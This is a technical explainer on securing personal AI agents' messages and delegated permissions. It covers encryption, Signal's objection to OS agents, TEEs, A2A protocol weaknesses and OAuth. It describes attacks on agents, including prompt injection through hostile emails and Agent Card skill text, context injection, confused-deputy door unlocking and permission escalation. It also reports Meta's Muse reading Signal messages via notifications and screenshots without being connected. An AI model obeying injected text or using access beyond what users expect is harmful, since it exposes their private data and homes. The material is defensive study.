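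Matter encrypts commands from a controller to a device, such as from a hub to a thermostat, so a router in the house can't read them. The encryption covers only that connection.

SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) comes closer to what the errand needs. It is part of AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started and later moved to the Linux Foundation. SLIM can carry MCP and A2A messages, and it uses MLS so that the nodes routing them can read a message's destination but not its content. In SLIM's 2025 releases, developers chose whether to use MLS for each session, so a buyer would have to ask whether an app built on SLIM is encrypted end to end.

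### A quantum-resistant design without tests

Budzyn and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company Orange, combine many of these parts in one design. They also prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break the public-key methods in use now. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once that becomes possible. A personal agent's messages may include medical or financial details, which could still be sensitive in fifteen years, unlike a record of when the heating came on.

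Replacing the old methods has a price. The new standard signature, ML-DSA, takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for the common ECDSA. Many battery-powered smart-home devices use a radio whose frames hold at most 127 bytes, so even the smallest ML-DSA signature would need at least 20 frames. The design avoids signatures during the opening exchange:

1. The agents publish their long-term public keys in a shared ledger, a blockchain that only approved parties can write to.
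2. An agent that wants to connect looks up the other's key and checks that it is still valid.
3. It uses the key to produce a secret and an encrypted version of that secret, and sends the encrypted version.
4. Only the holder of the matching private key can recover the secret. When the other agent continues with the right session keys, it has proved its identity without a signature or a certificate.
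5. The agents send their messages over this connection in signed COSE envelopes, so that a relay can't alter the contents unnoticed.

This exchange is called KEMTLS with pre-distributed keys. The new algorithms have had less scrutiny than the old ones, and researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, late in the selection process. Budzyn and colleagues therefore advise using old and new key exchange together for now, so that an attacker has to break both.

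The design also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a message obeys a rule without revealing the message. The proof shows only that the rule holds, so a made-up or malicious result passes if it has the permitted form. Creating the proofs may be too slow, and messages grow as each agent along the way adds its own proof.

Budzyn and colleagues report no test results. They call the study "primarily theoretical" and list what still needs measuring, including the overhead of the envelopes and whether KEMTLS shortens the connection time. The paper gives reasons for its choice of methods but no evidence that they work well together. A household could leave out the ledger, since pairing already gives each device the others' public keys. That would remove one of the weaknesses the paper identifies, which is that a removed agent can still connect for a short time until the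 ledger records its removal. For the errand, the envelope would also need encryption for the final recipient, because the paper describes signing it but not how to hide its contents from an orchestrator in between.

### What an observer learns from encrypted messages

The gateway still sees each message's destination, time and length. Suppose the phone sends the hub one message every Friday about an hour before the user gets home. After a few weeks, the gateway's operator can predict when she will get home without decrypting anything. If the message doesn't arrive one Friday, he can guess that the house is empty.

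The length of an encrypted message can also reveal its content. Common encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes, so "heating off" is still one byte longer than "heating on" after encryption. If a model sends its answer one token at a time, the packet sizes can show roughly how long each token is.

Padding every message to the same length, say 1,024 bytes, hides the difference in length between "on" and "off" with little overhead. Timing is harder to hide. The phone could send a dummy message every ten minutes and put a real order in the next available slot, but this would use battery power and delay the order by up to ten minutes. This method also stops working when the phone is offline. A household that hosts its own gateway doesn't share this information with a relay company, although its internet provider can still see some of the traffic.

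### Signal's objection to agents in the operating system

End-to-end encryption stops protecting a message when the recipient's app decrypts it for display, so an agent on the same phone may be able to read it. In November 2026, this led to a public dispute between Signal and the companies that make such agents.

According to Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, a Meta employee complained that the company's Muse AI had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she hadn't connected the apps. Reuters investigated with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. In their tests, Muse retrieved Signal messages on an Android phone by reading notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility permissions, which exist mainly for people with disabilities, to open Signal, take screenshots and extract the text. IBTimes UK's *Meta's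 Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that similar requests failed on an iPhone. Muse used permissions it had received during setup and didn't break any encryption.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had warned of this earlier. In a speech covered by Computer Weekly's *AI for Good*, she explained that Signal can protect messages because ordinary apps can't read each other's data. An agent built into the operating system bypasses that separation. On 20 November, she called such agents "an existential threat to Signal", and the app began to restrict screenshots by default.

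According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Signal blocks screenshots inside the app on iOS 27, and on Android it turns on its screen protection when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can switch both off. An agent may still find messages in the phone's files, and Signal has no reliable block on macOS. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* adds that third-party agents can still read notifications, and that the setting on one person's phone doesn't protect the copy of the conversation on the other person's phone. Signal therefore wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app a documented way to refuse AI access to its screen, files and notifications.

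In response to the Reuters findings, Meta said that an agent must see and use a person's computer to work for them, and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions the user has explicitly granted, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Google likewise said that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* reports that Google is considering more controls.

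In October, Apple added a setting that lets users exclude chosen apps from its own assistant, Siri AI (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*). A macOS update in November effectively closed the route Muse had used on the Mac, but The Korea Times notes that the update also introduced agent permissions that allow much the same access, with more warnings. Apple, Google and Microsoft didn't immediately comment on Signal's post. Signal says it is talking with Apple and Google and is "cautiously optimistic" about some operating system makers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

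Meta's answer relies on the owner's consent, which is weak if she doesn't realise that permission to read notifications includes her private messages. It also leaves out the other person in the conversation. If the partner's phone runs an agent with access to notifications, that agent's maker may receive the user's arrival time even if her own devices encrypted it. A Signal executive warns in Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane* that governments might then ask the maker for such data instead of trying to break the encryption.

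However, a complete ban would also block agents that people want to use with their messages. A possible compromise for the errand is a tool that could send one message to one contact, without access to the screen. That would be enough, because telling her partner when she lands doesn't require reading anything.

### What confidential computing can protect

The cloud agent poses a similar problem because the model on the server needs plain text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of computing on encrypted data at 100 to 10,000 times, which is impractical for a large model. Running the model at home avoids the server, but *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) notes that most phones don't have the computing power for very capable models.

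Confidential computing tries to keep the server's operator out with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The phone could use one like this:

1. The server starts the agent's software inside the TEE.
2. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running, that includes a fingerprint of the code and a key held inside the TEE.
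3. The phone checks the hardware's signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the published source code.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request with that key. A gateway can pass the request on without reading it.

Secure enclaves are meant to keep out the company that hosts the agent, which end-to-end encryption alone can't do. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, they separate who runs the chip from who secures it. The user then depends less on the cloud company and more on the chip's maker.

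WhatsApp already processes some messages for AI features this way. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the design uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, and should keep out the server's operating system and Meta's administrators. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the audit found several flaws that broke the intended privacy, and that Meta fixed them. A recurring danger is input that the attestation doesn't measure. For example, if the fingerprint left out a settings file, an operator could change the file to send data elsewhere, and the phone would still see the same fingerprint.

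How much protection remains against a determined operator is disputed. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers the foundations shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends local computing for anyone who wants AI in private conversations. A test described by Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* gives some reason for caution about smaller providers. A researcher planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes such requests, disconnected three providers, apparently including one that uses only TEEs. The sample is very small, and the disconnection alone doesn't show whether the TEE failed or the leak happened elsewhere.

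A TEE around the model may also leave out an agent's stored memory, its tools and the channels between agents, as Forough and colleagues note. In the errand, the cloud agent could read her inbox inside a TEE, but its question to the airline would still leave the protected area. If several agents handle a task in turn, the phone would need evidence about each of them. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with leakage through timing and other side effects of the computation.

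Signal's objection applies even if the hardware works perfectly. According to Help Net Security, Signal argues that platform companies would still decide which privacy guarantees to offer. A TEE can protect a message that Muse has copied from Signal to a server, but that doesn't settle whether Muse should have copied it. A TEE also doesn't stop an agent from following a hostile instruction in an email, since the agent can do so while running the attested code exactly as published.

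Sending the cloud less information is simpler than protecting everything there. The cloud agent can track the flight without access to her inbox or location, and the phone can send the hub an encrypted order without exposing it to the cloud agent.

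## Using the A2A protocol and closing its gaps

The user can decide how her own devices protect their messages, but her partner chose his own agent, possibly from another company. A2A gives the two agents a shared way to exchange tasks. Version 1.0.0 came out on 12 March 2026, according to AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*. This version defines the exchange in detail but leaves many security decisions to each agent's developers.

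### One task from discovery to completion

Suppose the flight is late. The user's cloud agent has to tell her partner's agent when she lands, and it also needs to know whether he will be at home, because that affects the heating. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, divide an A2A exchange into six stages. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, they could go like this:

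1. Discovery: Her agent downloads his agent's Agent Card to find its address and login methods.
2. Authentication: Her agent gets a credential outside A2A, for example when her partner approves it on a login page. It then sends the credential with every request.
3. Initiation: Her agent sends a message with the arrival time and the question. His agent either answers directly or creates a task with a task ID. It can also assign a context ID, which groups related tasks into one conversation.
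4. Task execution: His agent works on the task. Her agent can ask for the status now and then, keep a stream open, or register a webhook, which is a web address where his agent sends updates.
5. Interruption: His agent may need to know whether she wants a lift from the airport. It sets the task to "input required", and her agent replies with the same task ID. If his agent needs a login or an approval, it sets the task to "authorization required" instead.
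6. Termination: The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The answer, "home from noon", comes back as an artifact.

Her agent should take the answer from the artifact. The specification warns against relying on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some. After reconnecting, her agent can fetch the finished task and read the result.

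His agent may also receive the same message twice. Every message has an ID, but the specification doesn't require his agent to use it to detect duplicates. Receiving the arrival time twice is harmless, but receiving an order to move a meeting back an hour twice could move it back two hours. The two agents could add a message number and an expiry time through A2A's extension fields, if both support the same extension.

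His agent also needs a web address that her agent can reach. A phone rarely has one, so his cloud agent or gateway would have to receive the task.

### What the specification requires

The specification separates what agents must do, should do and may do.

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in real use | Required |
| Checking the caller's credential on every request | Required |
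| Checking the caller's permission on every operation | Required, but each agent sets its own rules |
| Sending a credential with each webhook update, and checking it | Required |
| Checking the other server's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| Refusing webhook addresses inside a private network | Recommended |
| Giving the same error for "no such task" and "not your task" | Recommended |
| Signing the Agent Card | Optional |
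| Detecting duplicate messages | Optional |

A2A recommends that clients check certificates but doesn't require it, so a client that never checks them can meet every absolute requirement and still send the arrival time to an impostor over an encrypted connection. The permission rule only requires an agent to apply its own rules, so an agent that lets every logged-in client do everything also complies.

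### What a signature on an Agent Card proves

Her agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust the card. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a framework that supports A2A, explains that someone who substitutes a card can direct requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fake card is identical to a trusted one except for the address.

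Signing works like this:

1. The operator of his agent converts the card to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces.
2. The operator signs this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's name and possibly a web address for the public key.
3. Her agent converts the card it received to the same standard form and checks the signature.

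The standard form keeps a signature valid when a relay reorders the card's fields. But an attacker who replaces the whole card can sign it with his own key and include a link to that key. A client that follows the link will find the signature valid. The user's agent should therefore check the signature with a key it received when the two agents paired.

A personal agent has no key for verifying the signature on an airline agent's card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends that clients have a policy covering which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is withdrawn. Developers also have to turn the checks on. In AG2, signing a card and verifying one are separate settings, so an operator can sign a card that no client verifies.

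A signature doesn't make the card's text safe either. Ghumare points out that the skill descriptions go into the client's model, so they can contain a prompt injection.

### Whether consumer agents use A2A

A2A's designers intended it for organisations. The specification lists "enterprise ready" among its principles, and business products already support version 1.0, including the one described in MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*. Huawei's phone assistant is the clearest example of A2A working in a consumer product, but it connects to apps, which is easier than connecting two people's agents from different makers. It is unclear whether Muse, Gemini Spark or Alexa+ would accept an A2A task from another person's agent.

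Two agents that support A2A may still fail to connect. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but a client that follows the specification can read the cards of only ten. This may be partly because version 1.0 changed the card and message formats. Ghumare notes that the official software libraries include a compatibility mode for the previous version, 0.3.

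### Eleven weaknesses that remain when everyone obeys the rules

Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that the specification doesn't prevent. Their attacker logs in with a genuine credential, sends only valid messages and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The attacker can be the client, the agent that receives the task, or an agent in between. A product that fully follows the specification could still be vulnerable to these attacks unless its developers added their own protections.

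Their tool, A2ABreak, works in four steps:

1. Language models turn the specification into 929 short formal statements. They extract the definitions and the rules separately, then check both against the original text.
2. The tool selects the 283 statements that describe a change of state and builds a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that lead from one to another. After merging duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
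3. A model searches the map for problems such as a sensitive step with no permission check.
4. A further pass tries to refute each candidate, by tracing the attack through the map and searching the specification for a rule that would prevent it. Three of the authors then review the candidates that remain.

One full run cost about $41 in model fees. An earlier, partly automated project on mobile network specifications needed about 2,800 hours of expert labelling, according to Lotfi and colleagues.

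The paper reports eleven weaknesses. It explains three in detail but gives only a name, a category and specification sections for the other eight, so the descriptions of those eight below are interpretations.

| Stage | Weakness | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises a skill it doesn't have |
| Discovery | Unclear trust in signing keys | A client accepts a key supplied by the attacker's own card |
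| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A client enters another client's conversation |
| Execution | Updates after revocation | An open stream keeps sending updates to a client that has lost access |
| Execution | No integrity check on result chunks | A result arrives in pieces, and nobody notices that one has changed |
| Execution | Concurrent access | A task changes between the permission check and the action |
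| Execution | Unverified webhook address | An agent sends updates to an address that the client doesn't own |
| Interruption | Growing permission | A login in the middle of a task gives more access than the task needs |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Nobody can tell whose request started a chain |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for each other forever |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task never ends |

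The missing timeout could easily stall the errand even without an attacker. If she is in the air when his agent asks whether she needs a lift, the task may stay paused until someone notices.

According to Ghumare, who read the A2A specification in August, an agent must not assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task. That rule seems to limit the growing permission, though perhaps not fully.

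### Entering another client's conversation

Suppose her partner's agent also accepts tasks from a courier company's agent, and the courier's agent has learned the context ID of the user's conversation.

1. The courier's agent logs in with its own credential.
2. It sends a message with her context ID and no task ID.
3. His agent checks that the context ID and task ID belong together. Since there is no task ID, the check passes.
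4. His agent creates a new task in her conversation, and its model reads the earlier messages before answering.

The courier's agent could learn when she lands and that nobody is home until noon. It could also add a false statement, such as a new arrival time, which would influence her own agent's later answers to her.

The attacker needs the context ID. The specification suggests unique identifiers such as UUIDs, which are impractical to guess if they are random. The attacker would probably have to find the ID in a log or get it from another agent. In MuleSoft's product, each broker (an agent that passes work to others) creates its own context ID for the requests it receives, so an ID from one hop should not work at the next.

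Lotfi and colleagues propose that an agent record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it. They argue that the current permission rules cover only tasks. This is debatable, because the specification requires a permission check on every operation and mentions "tasks and other resources". AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) also interprets the rule as covering every operation. But the specification never states that a context has an owner, so a developer could reasonably believe it is enough to check that the courier's agent may send messages, without checking whose conversation it is joining. The proposed rule would remove this ambiguity.

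### Losing track of who made the request

A2A identifies only the agent at the other end of the current connection. Suppose a user asks her cloud agent to rebook a cancelled flight. The cloud agent asks a travel company's agent, which asks the airline's agent. The airline's agent can identify the travel company as the caller, but A2A gives it no way to verify that the request began with the user.

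The airline's agent now needs access to her booking and sets its task to "authorization required". The travel agent passes this request to her cloud agent, which passes it to her. She sees a request from her own agent, with no reliable record of which company needs the login or how many agents are in between. A dishonest travel agent could make up a request of its own. If she sends a credential back through the chain, the travel agent could keep it and reuse it.

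Ghumare advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it. This prevents the travel agent from copying the credential, but the user still has to know which agent needs it, and A2A doesn't provide a trustworthy way to find out.

Lotfi and colleagues propose closing the gap by requiring each authorization request to include a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain. The credential would also work only for the intended recipient and only when the right agent presents it. All the agents would have to support this, so Lotfi and colleagues want it in the protocol itself.

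The errand is less exposed because it has few hops. But when the cloud agent forwards a note the phone agent wrote, the partner's agent can verify only the cloud agent.

### Advertising skills that nobody has checked

In an Agent Card, a skill consists mostly of text written by the agent's operator: a name, a description and some tags. A signature proves who published the card but not that the agent can perform the skills listed.

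Suppose the cloud agent searches for an agent that can report flight delays. It finds one that claims this skill on its card, logs in and sends the booking reference. The other agent keeps the reference and returns an invented arrival time. A2A raises no error, and the false time then goes to the laptop, the hub and her partner.

Under the proposed repair, a third party would sign a statement linking the skill to the agent, its key and an expiry date. Before sending a sensitive task, the client would check this statement with a key from its own list of trusted parties, rather than following a link in the card. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, the statement wouldn't prove anything about how the agent behaves later, so a genuine flight agent could still give a wrong answer.

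Her partner's agent is less of a problem because she doesn't choose it for its skills. For the airline's agent, she could configure the address given on the airline's official website instead of searching for it.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses to the A2A maintainers, along with their proposed fixes. Their paper doesn't list the skill weakness among those they reported. The A2A Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but the paper doesn't describe the response or mention any adopted change. Until a new version fixes these weaknesses, developers have to add the protections themselves.

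### How strong the evidence is

Five discovery runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one and accepted 16. The tool's own authors then reviewed those 16 and removed one duplicate and four false positives, which left 11 of 15 distinct candidates, or 73.3%. Human review was essential because the automated check caught only one of the five false findings. The paper reports no outside review.

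The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported findings that are real, with recall R, the share of real weaknesses that the tool finds:

```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
   = 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1)
   = 0.846
```

The F1 score therefore assumes a recall of 100%, which is correct only if the tool's list of candidates included every real weakness. Nobody knows whether it did. The 73.3% is informative, but the F1 score adds almost nothing to it.

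The tool can miss parts of a protocol. In a separate test by Lotfi and colleagues on 14 protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of the 108 states but only 210 of the 297 transitions, even when a language model matched differently worded labels. If its map of A2A has similar omissions, the tool could miss other attacks.

Lotfi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find attacks from the specification alone. Two runs produced nine candidates, and their verification step rejected all of them, mainly because existing rules prevented the attacks. This suggests the map helps, although A2ABreak had five runs and the model alone had two.

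The three main findings were tested with formal models, which software searched for a sequence of events that breaks a security rule. The software found an attack in every model, even though each included A2A's existing protections. With the proposed repair added, the rule held. This supports the logic of the three attacks, provided the models represent the specification correctly.

The researchers didn't attack any deployed product, so the number of vulnerable agents is unknown. They also counted a protection as missing if the specification vaguely leaves it to developers. A maintainer could reply that some of this freedom is deliberate. The eleven findings are best understood as protections that a buyer can't assume a product has just because it "supports A2A".

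### How MCP and ANP compare

MCP has a simpler trust problem because the user's application decides which tool servers to connect to and when to call them. But MCP doesn't require a check that ties a tool to its provider's identity, as Anbiaee and colleagues point out in their February 2026 threat model. An agent connected to several servers may therefore run a tool from the wrong one. For example, if two servers offered a tool called "set temperature", the command could go to the wrong company.

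The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is closer to A2A in purpose. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which let an agent prove control of an identity without a single central issuer. Its lowest layer also provides end-to-end encryption. Above that layer, agents can negotiate which protocol to use for a task.

ANP therefore has an advantage on encryption, but this doesn't make it safer overall. Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous security assessments of ANP under attack. ANP may have fewer known flaws partly because fewer people have looked for them. A DID also doesn't show that an agent is honest or that its owner permits a particular request.

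### InterSAGE as an alternative design

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose adding identity and permission checks to existing protocols, so agents could keep using A2A's messages. Each agent would have an Agent Identity Card signed by a registry:

```
identity card = registry's signature over
                (agent's DID, agent's public key, maximum permissions)
```

Before issuing the card, the registry checks who developed the agent, which code it runs, who operates it and where. An attacker who took over the operator's account couldn't pass off different code as the original, because the registry checks the code separately.

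InterSAGE also replaces free-text descriptions of skills with signed credentials. The author of a skill, or the provider of a tool, signs a credential that names one agent, so another agent can't copy it. When two agents connect, they calculate which permissions both agents' limits allow, and local rules can only reduce these. If an agent passes work to another, the second can receive only some of the first one's permissions. Each agent also signs a record of its actions, in which each entry depends on the previous one.

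This would address several of A2ABreak's findings, especially unverified skills and lost identity. But a skill credential shows where the skill came from, not whether the agent uses it honestly. The record of actions also depends on trusted software on the agent's own machine, so a dishonest operator who controls that software could presumably leave entries out.

Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests for later publications. Their design also needs a registry that both agents' makers accept. For a couple whose agents have already paired, stored keys and a short list of permissions would give much of the benefit with a much simpler design.

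### A checklist for an A2A link

1. Exchange the agents' addresses and card-signing keys during pairing. Reject a card with a missing or invalid signature, and ask the user before accepting a new address or a weaker login method.
2. Check the TLS certificate on every connection, even though the specification only recommends it.
3. Give each client its own credential. Her agent's credential should let it send his agent a note or a question, and nothing more.
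4. Tie every context to the client that created it, and reject other clients even if they know the ID.
5. Add a number and an expiry time to each request that causes an action, and reject duplicates.
6. Treat skill descriptions and replies as untrusted text. Choose agents that will receive private data by a verified address, not by what their cards claim.
7. Never send a login back through a chain of agents. Give it directly to the service that needs it, after checking which agent asked and why.
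8. Set a time limit for paused tasks and a maximum number of hops for delegated ones.
9. Send webhook updates only to addresses that the client has proved it controls, with a separate secret for each task.
10. Close open streams as soon as a client loses access.
11. After a lost connection, fetch the task again and read its final state and artifact before acting on the result.

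## Limiting the authority one agent passes to another

Suppose the cloud agent sends the hub an order to unlock the front door at 14:00. The signature matches the key from pairing, the message number is new, and the order hasn't expired. The order is genuine, but the user only asked the cloud agent to watch her flight and keep the heating off, so the hub should reject it.

### The confused deputy

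The hub can open the door because the user gave it control of the lock. If it carries out every order from a paired device, anyone who can influence a paired device can control the lock too. For example, a hostile email about a waiting courier could lead the cloud agent to tell the hub to open the door, and the hub would then be acting for the email's author.

Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 paper that named it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and nothing linked its permissions to the user it was working for.

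To prevent this, each request should come with its own permission, and the recipient should use only that permission, even if its own permissions allow more. The hub would then reject the order to unlock the door, because nobody gave the cloud agent permission to control the lock.

### Rules for passing permission on

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system layer that controls which permissions one agent may pass to another. The second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's and can't outlast them, and a chain of agents has a maximum length. Withdrawing the first agent's permission also ends every permission derived from it. In a household, it is also useful for each permission to name its recipient and purpose.

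For the heating, the permissions could look like this:

| | Phone to cloud agent | Cloud agent to hub agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cloud agent | Hub agent |
| Actions | Read flight status; turn heating on or off | Turn heating off |
| Purpose | Friday flight errand | Friday flight errand |
| Expires | 18:00 | 15:00 |
| May pass it on | Once | No |

AgentKernel combines permissions much as InterSAGE does, by allowing only actions that appear in every source. For this order, the hub would calculate:

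```
phone's grant         {flight status, heating on, heating off}
cloud agent's grant   {heating off}
hub's own powers      {heating on, heating off, lights, door}

in all three          {heating off}
```

An order to unlock the door fails because the door isn't in the result. It still fails if the cloud agent adds the door to its own grant, because the door isn't in the phone's grant. The laptop can't use a copy of the grant because it isn't the named recipient, and the grant expires at 15:00.

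These limits work only if the hub can check the phone's grant itself. If the hub receives only the cloud agent's grant, a compromised cloud agent can write "heating and door" in it, and the hub can't tell whether the phone granted both. A2A has no reliable record of who started a chain of requests, so the agents have to add one.

The purpose is the hardest part to check. The hub can confirm that the order and both grants name the Friday errand, but not that turning the heating off at 13:00 helps with the errand, particularly if her partner is at home.

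### OAuth tokens for outside services

The user can choose the rules for her own hub, but her calendar belongs to a company that probably accepts OAuth tokens. Suppose the laptop is asleep and the cloud agent has to move the meeting. The phone could share its own calendar token, but that token may cover far more than one meeting and last for weeks. With OAuth token exchange, the cloud agent gets a separate one:

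1. The phone gives the cloud agent a token that only shows that the agent is working for the user.
2. The cloud agent sends this token to the login service and asks for permission to edit calendar events.
3. The login service checks the token and its own rules about which agents may act for her.
4. It issues a new, short-lived token that names the user, the cloud agent acting for her, and the calendar.

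Someone who steals the new token can access only calendar events, and only for a few minutes, instead of everything the phone can reach. The calendar can also log that the cloud agent made the change. OAuth allows a simpler form, called impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user, so her actions and her agent's look the same in the log.

If the cloud agent passes the work on, the next token can list both agents. But Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording the chain doesn't reduce the agents' authority at each step. The login service's policy determines how much permission the new token carries. Under the standard, the calendar bases its decision on the current agent and treats earlier ones as information only.

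An audience limit names the service that should accept a token. Suppose the cloud agent also sends a token to a restaurant's booking service. A dishonest operator there could try that token on her calendar, but the calendar would reject it because the token names the booking service. This works only if the calendar checks the audience. An audience limit doesn't stop someone from stealing a token meant for the calendar and using it there.

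Binding a token to the sender's key makes a copy stolen from a log useless on another computer. In one version, called DPoP, the token contains a fingerprint of the cloud agent's public key. With each request, the agent signs a short proof that covers the web address, the time and a unique ID, and the calendar checks the signature against the fingerprint. Malware on the agent's server can still use the key, and the agent itself can misuse it if it follows instructions in a hostile email.

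The permission may still be too broad, because an ordinary calendar scope often covers every event. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, can describe a permission in more detail, for example by naming one event and a range of times. The calendar service has to support this, and the user can't add it herself.

### Using a secret without holding it

All of these methods leave the agent with a credential it can reuse. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) consider this unsafe for a program that may follow instructions in a web page. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) adds a custodian, a program that stores the user's passwords and tokens and uses them on an agent's behalf. The custodian could run on her home gateway or on a hosted server, but never inside the agent.

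Suppose the airline cancels her flight while she is still at the gate, and the cloud agent finds a seat at 17:20:

1. The agent writes an ordinary booking request, with a reference where the password would go.
2. The custodian turns the request into a fixed description *o*, which states the action, the account, the details, an expiry time and the number of uses. It sends *o* and a fresh random value *r* to her phone.
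3. The phone displays the description, and she approves it with her fingerprint. A passkey on the phone signs H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The same step produces a key that unlocks the stored password.
4. The phone encrypts the signature and the unlocking key for the custodian and sends them.
5. The custodian checks that *r* is unused and that the signature fits *o*. It then unlocks the password, makes the booking and returns only the result to the agent.

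If the agent changes the seat to business class after she approves, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. If someone sends the approval again, the custodian rejects it because *r* can be used only once. Meta says Muse uses placeholders in a similar way, so the model never sees a password. SUDP also ties each use of the password to the user's approval, and the custodian's stored files don't reveal the password without a key from her phone.

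When the user approves on a separate phone, a compromised agent can't press the button or alter what the screen shows. The agent can carry the encrypted approval to the custodian but can't read it. The phone must first get the custodian's genuine public key, as in pairing, because an attacker who substituted another key would receive the unlocking key.

The errand of moving the meeting is harder, because she can't approve anything during the flight. SUDP also has standing grants, which work repeatedly until they expire. Yu and colleagues suggest them for low-risk jobs such as reading an inbox. They don't fit this errand well, because the agent can't add important details after approval and she doesn't know the new time before take-off. She could approve a list of exact times with one signature, but the agent could then move the meeting more than once. A standing grant also weakens the protection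 of stored secrets. The custodian's record of an accepted grant contains the unlocking key, so an attacker with that record and the stored files no longer needs her phone.

In a test on one machine, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of a real passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and approve each request. Yu and colleagues give written proofs for six of their seven security properties, under stated assumptions, but haven't checked them with a proof tool. The seventh, keeping the custodian's memory secret while it uses a password, would require confidential computing. The custodian will also carry out a harmful request if she approves it.

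### A test with four participants

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested whether an agent at the end of an A2A chain can check the permission it receives. Their example was a medical claim with invented data. A client sends a reimbursement request to a patient's agent, which calls a hospital's agent, which calls an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent can see that the hospital's agent sent the last request, but it also has to check what the patient's side authorized.

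The researchers added three layers of protection to plain A2A, one at a time:

| Setup | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Layer 1 | Signed details about the direct sender | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Layer 2 | Evidence of the original permission, the agents in the chain and an expiry time | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
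| Layer 3 | A signature on each request, covering its text, sender and recipient | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

Layers 2 and 3 also use separate random values to detect replays, so the insurer can reject a newly signed request that reuses an old permission. With all three layers, 95% of runs took less than about 13 milliseconds. The checks themselves would therefore hardly delay a heating order, but these times exclude network delays.

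Donno and colleagues tried 15 kinds of attack, and the system rejected 14. They repeated five of these 100 times each: impersonating a sender, altering the text, altering the protected data, replaying a request and replaying a permission. The system rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate requests. These results show that the program behaves consistently on the same inputs, but the researchers caution against treating them as a detection rate for other attacks. The program also loses its lists of used random values when it restarts, so a hub built this way might accept a replayed message after a power cut if the message hadn't expired.

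In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added "approve reimbursement" to the permission that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the chain ended at the insurer. It didn't compare the permissions from one step to the next, so it didn't detect the addition. The researchers tested only the path check. To use this attack against the whole system, an outsider would have needed the secret key that protects the layer 2 evidence.

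In a second experiment, the hospital's agent had that key. Layer 2 uses an HMAC, a check value that anyone with a shared secret key can verify and create. The hospital's agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, calculated a new check value and signed the request with its own key. The request passed every check. In the household, a cloud agent that shared such a key with the hub could add the door to its own permission in the same way.

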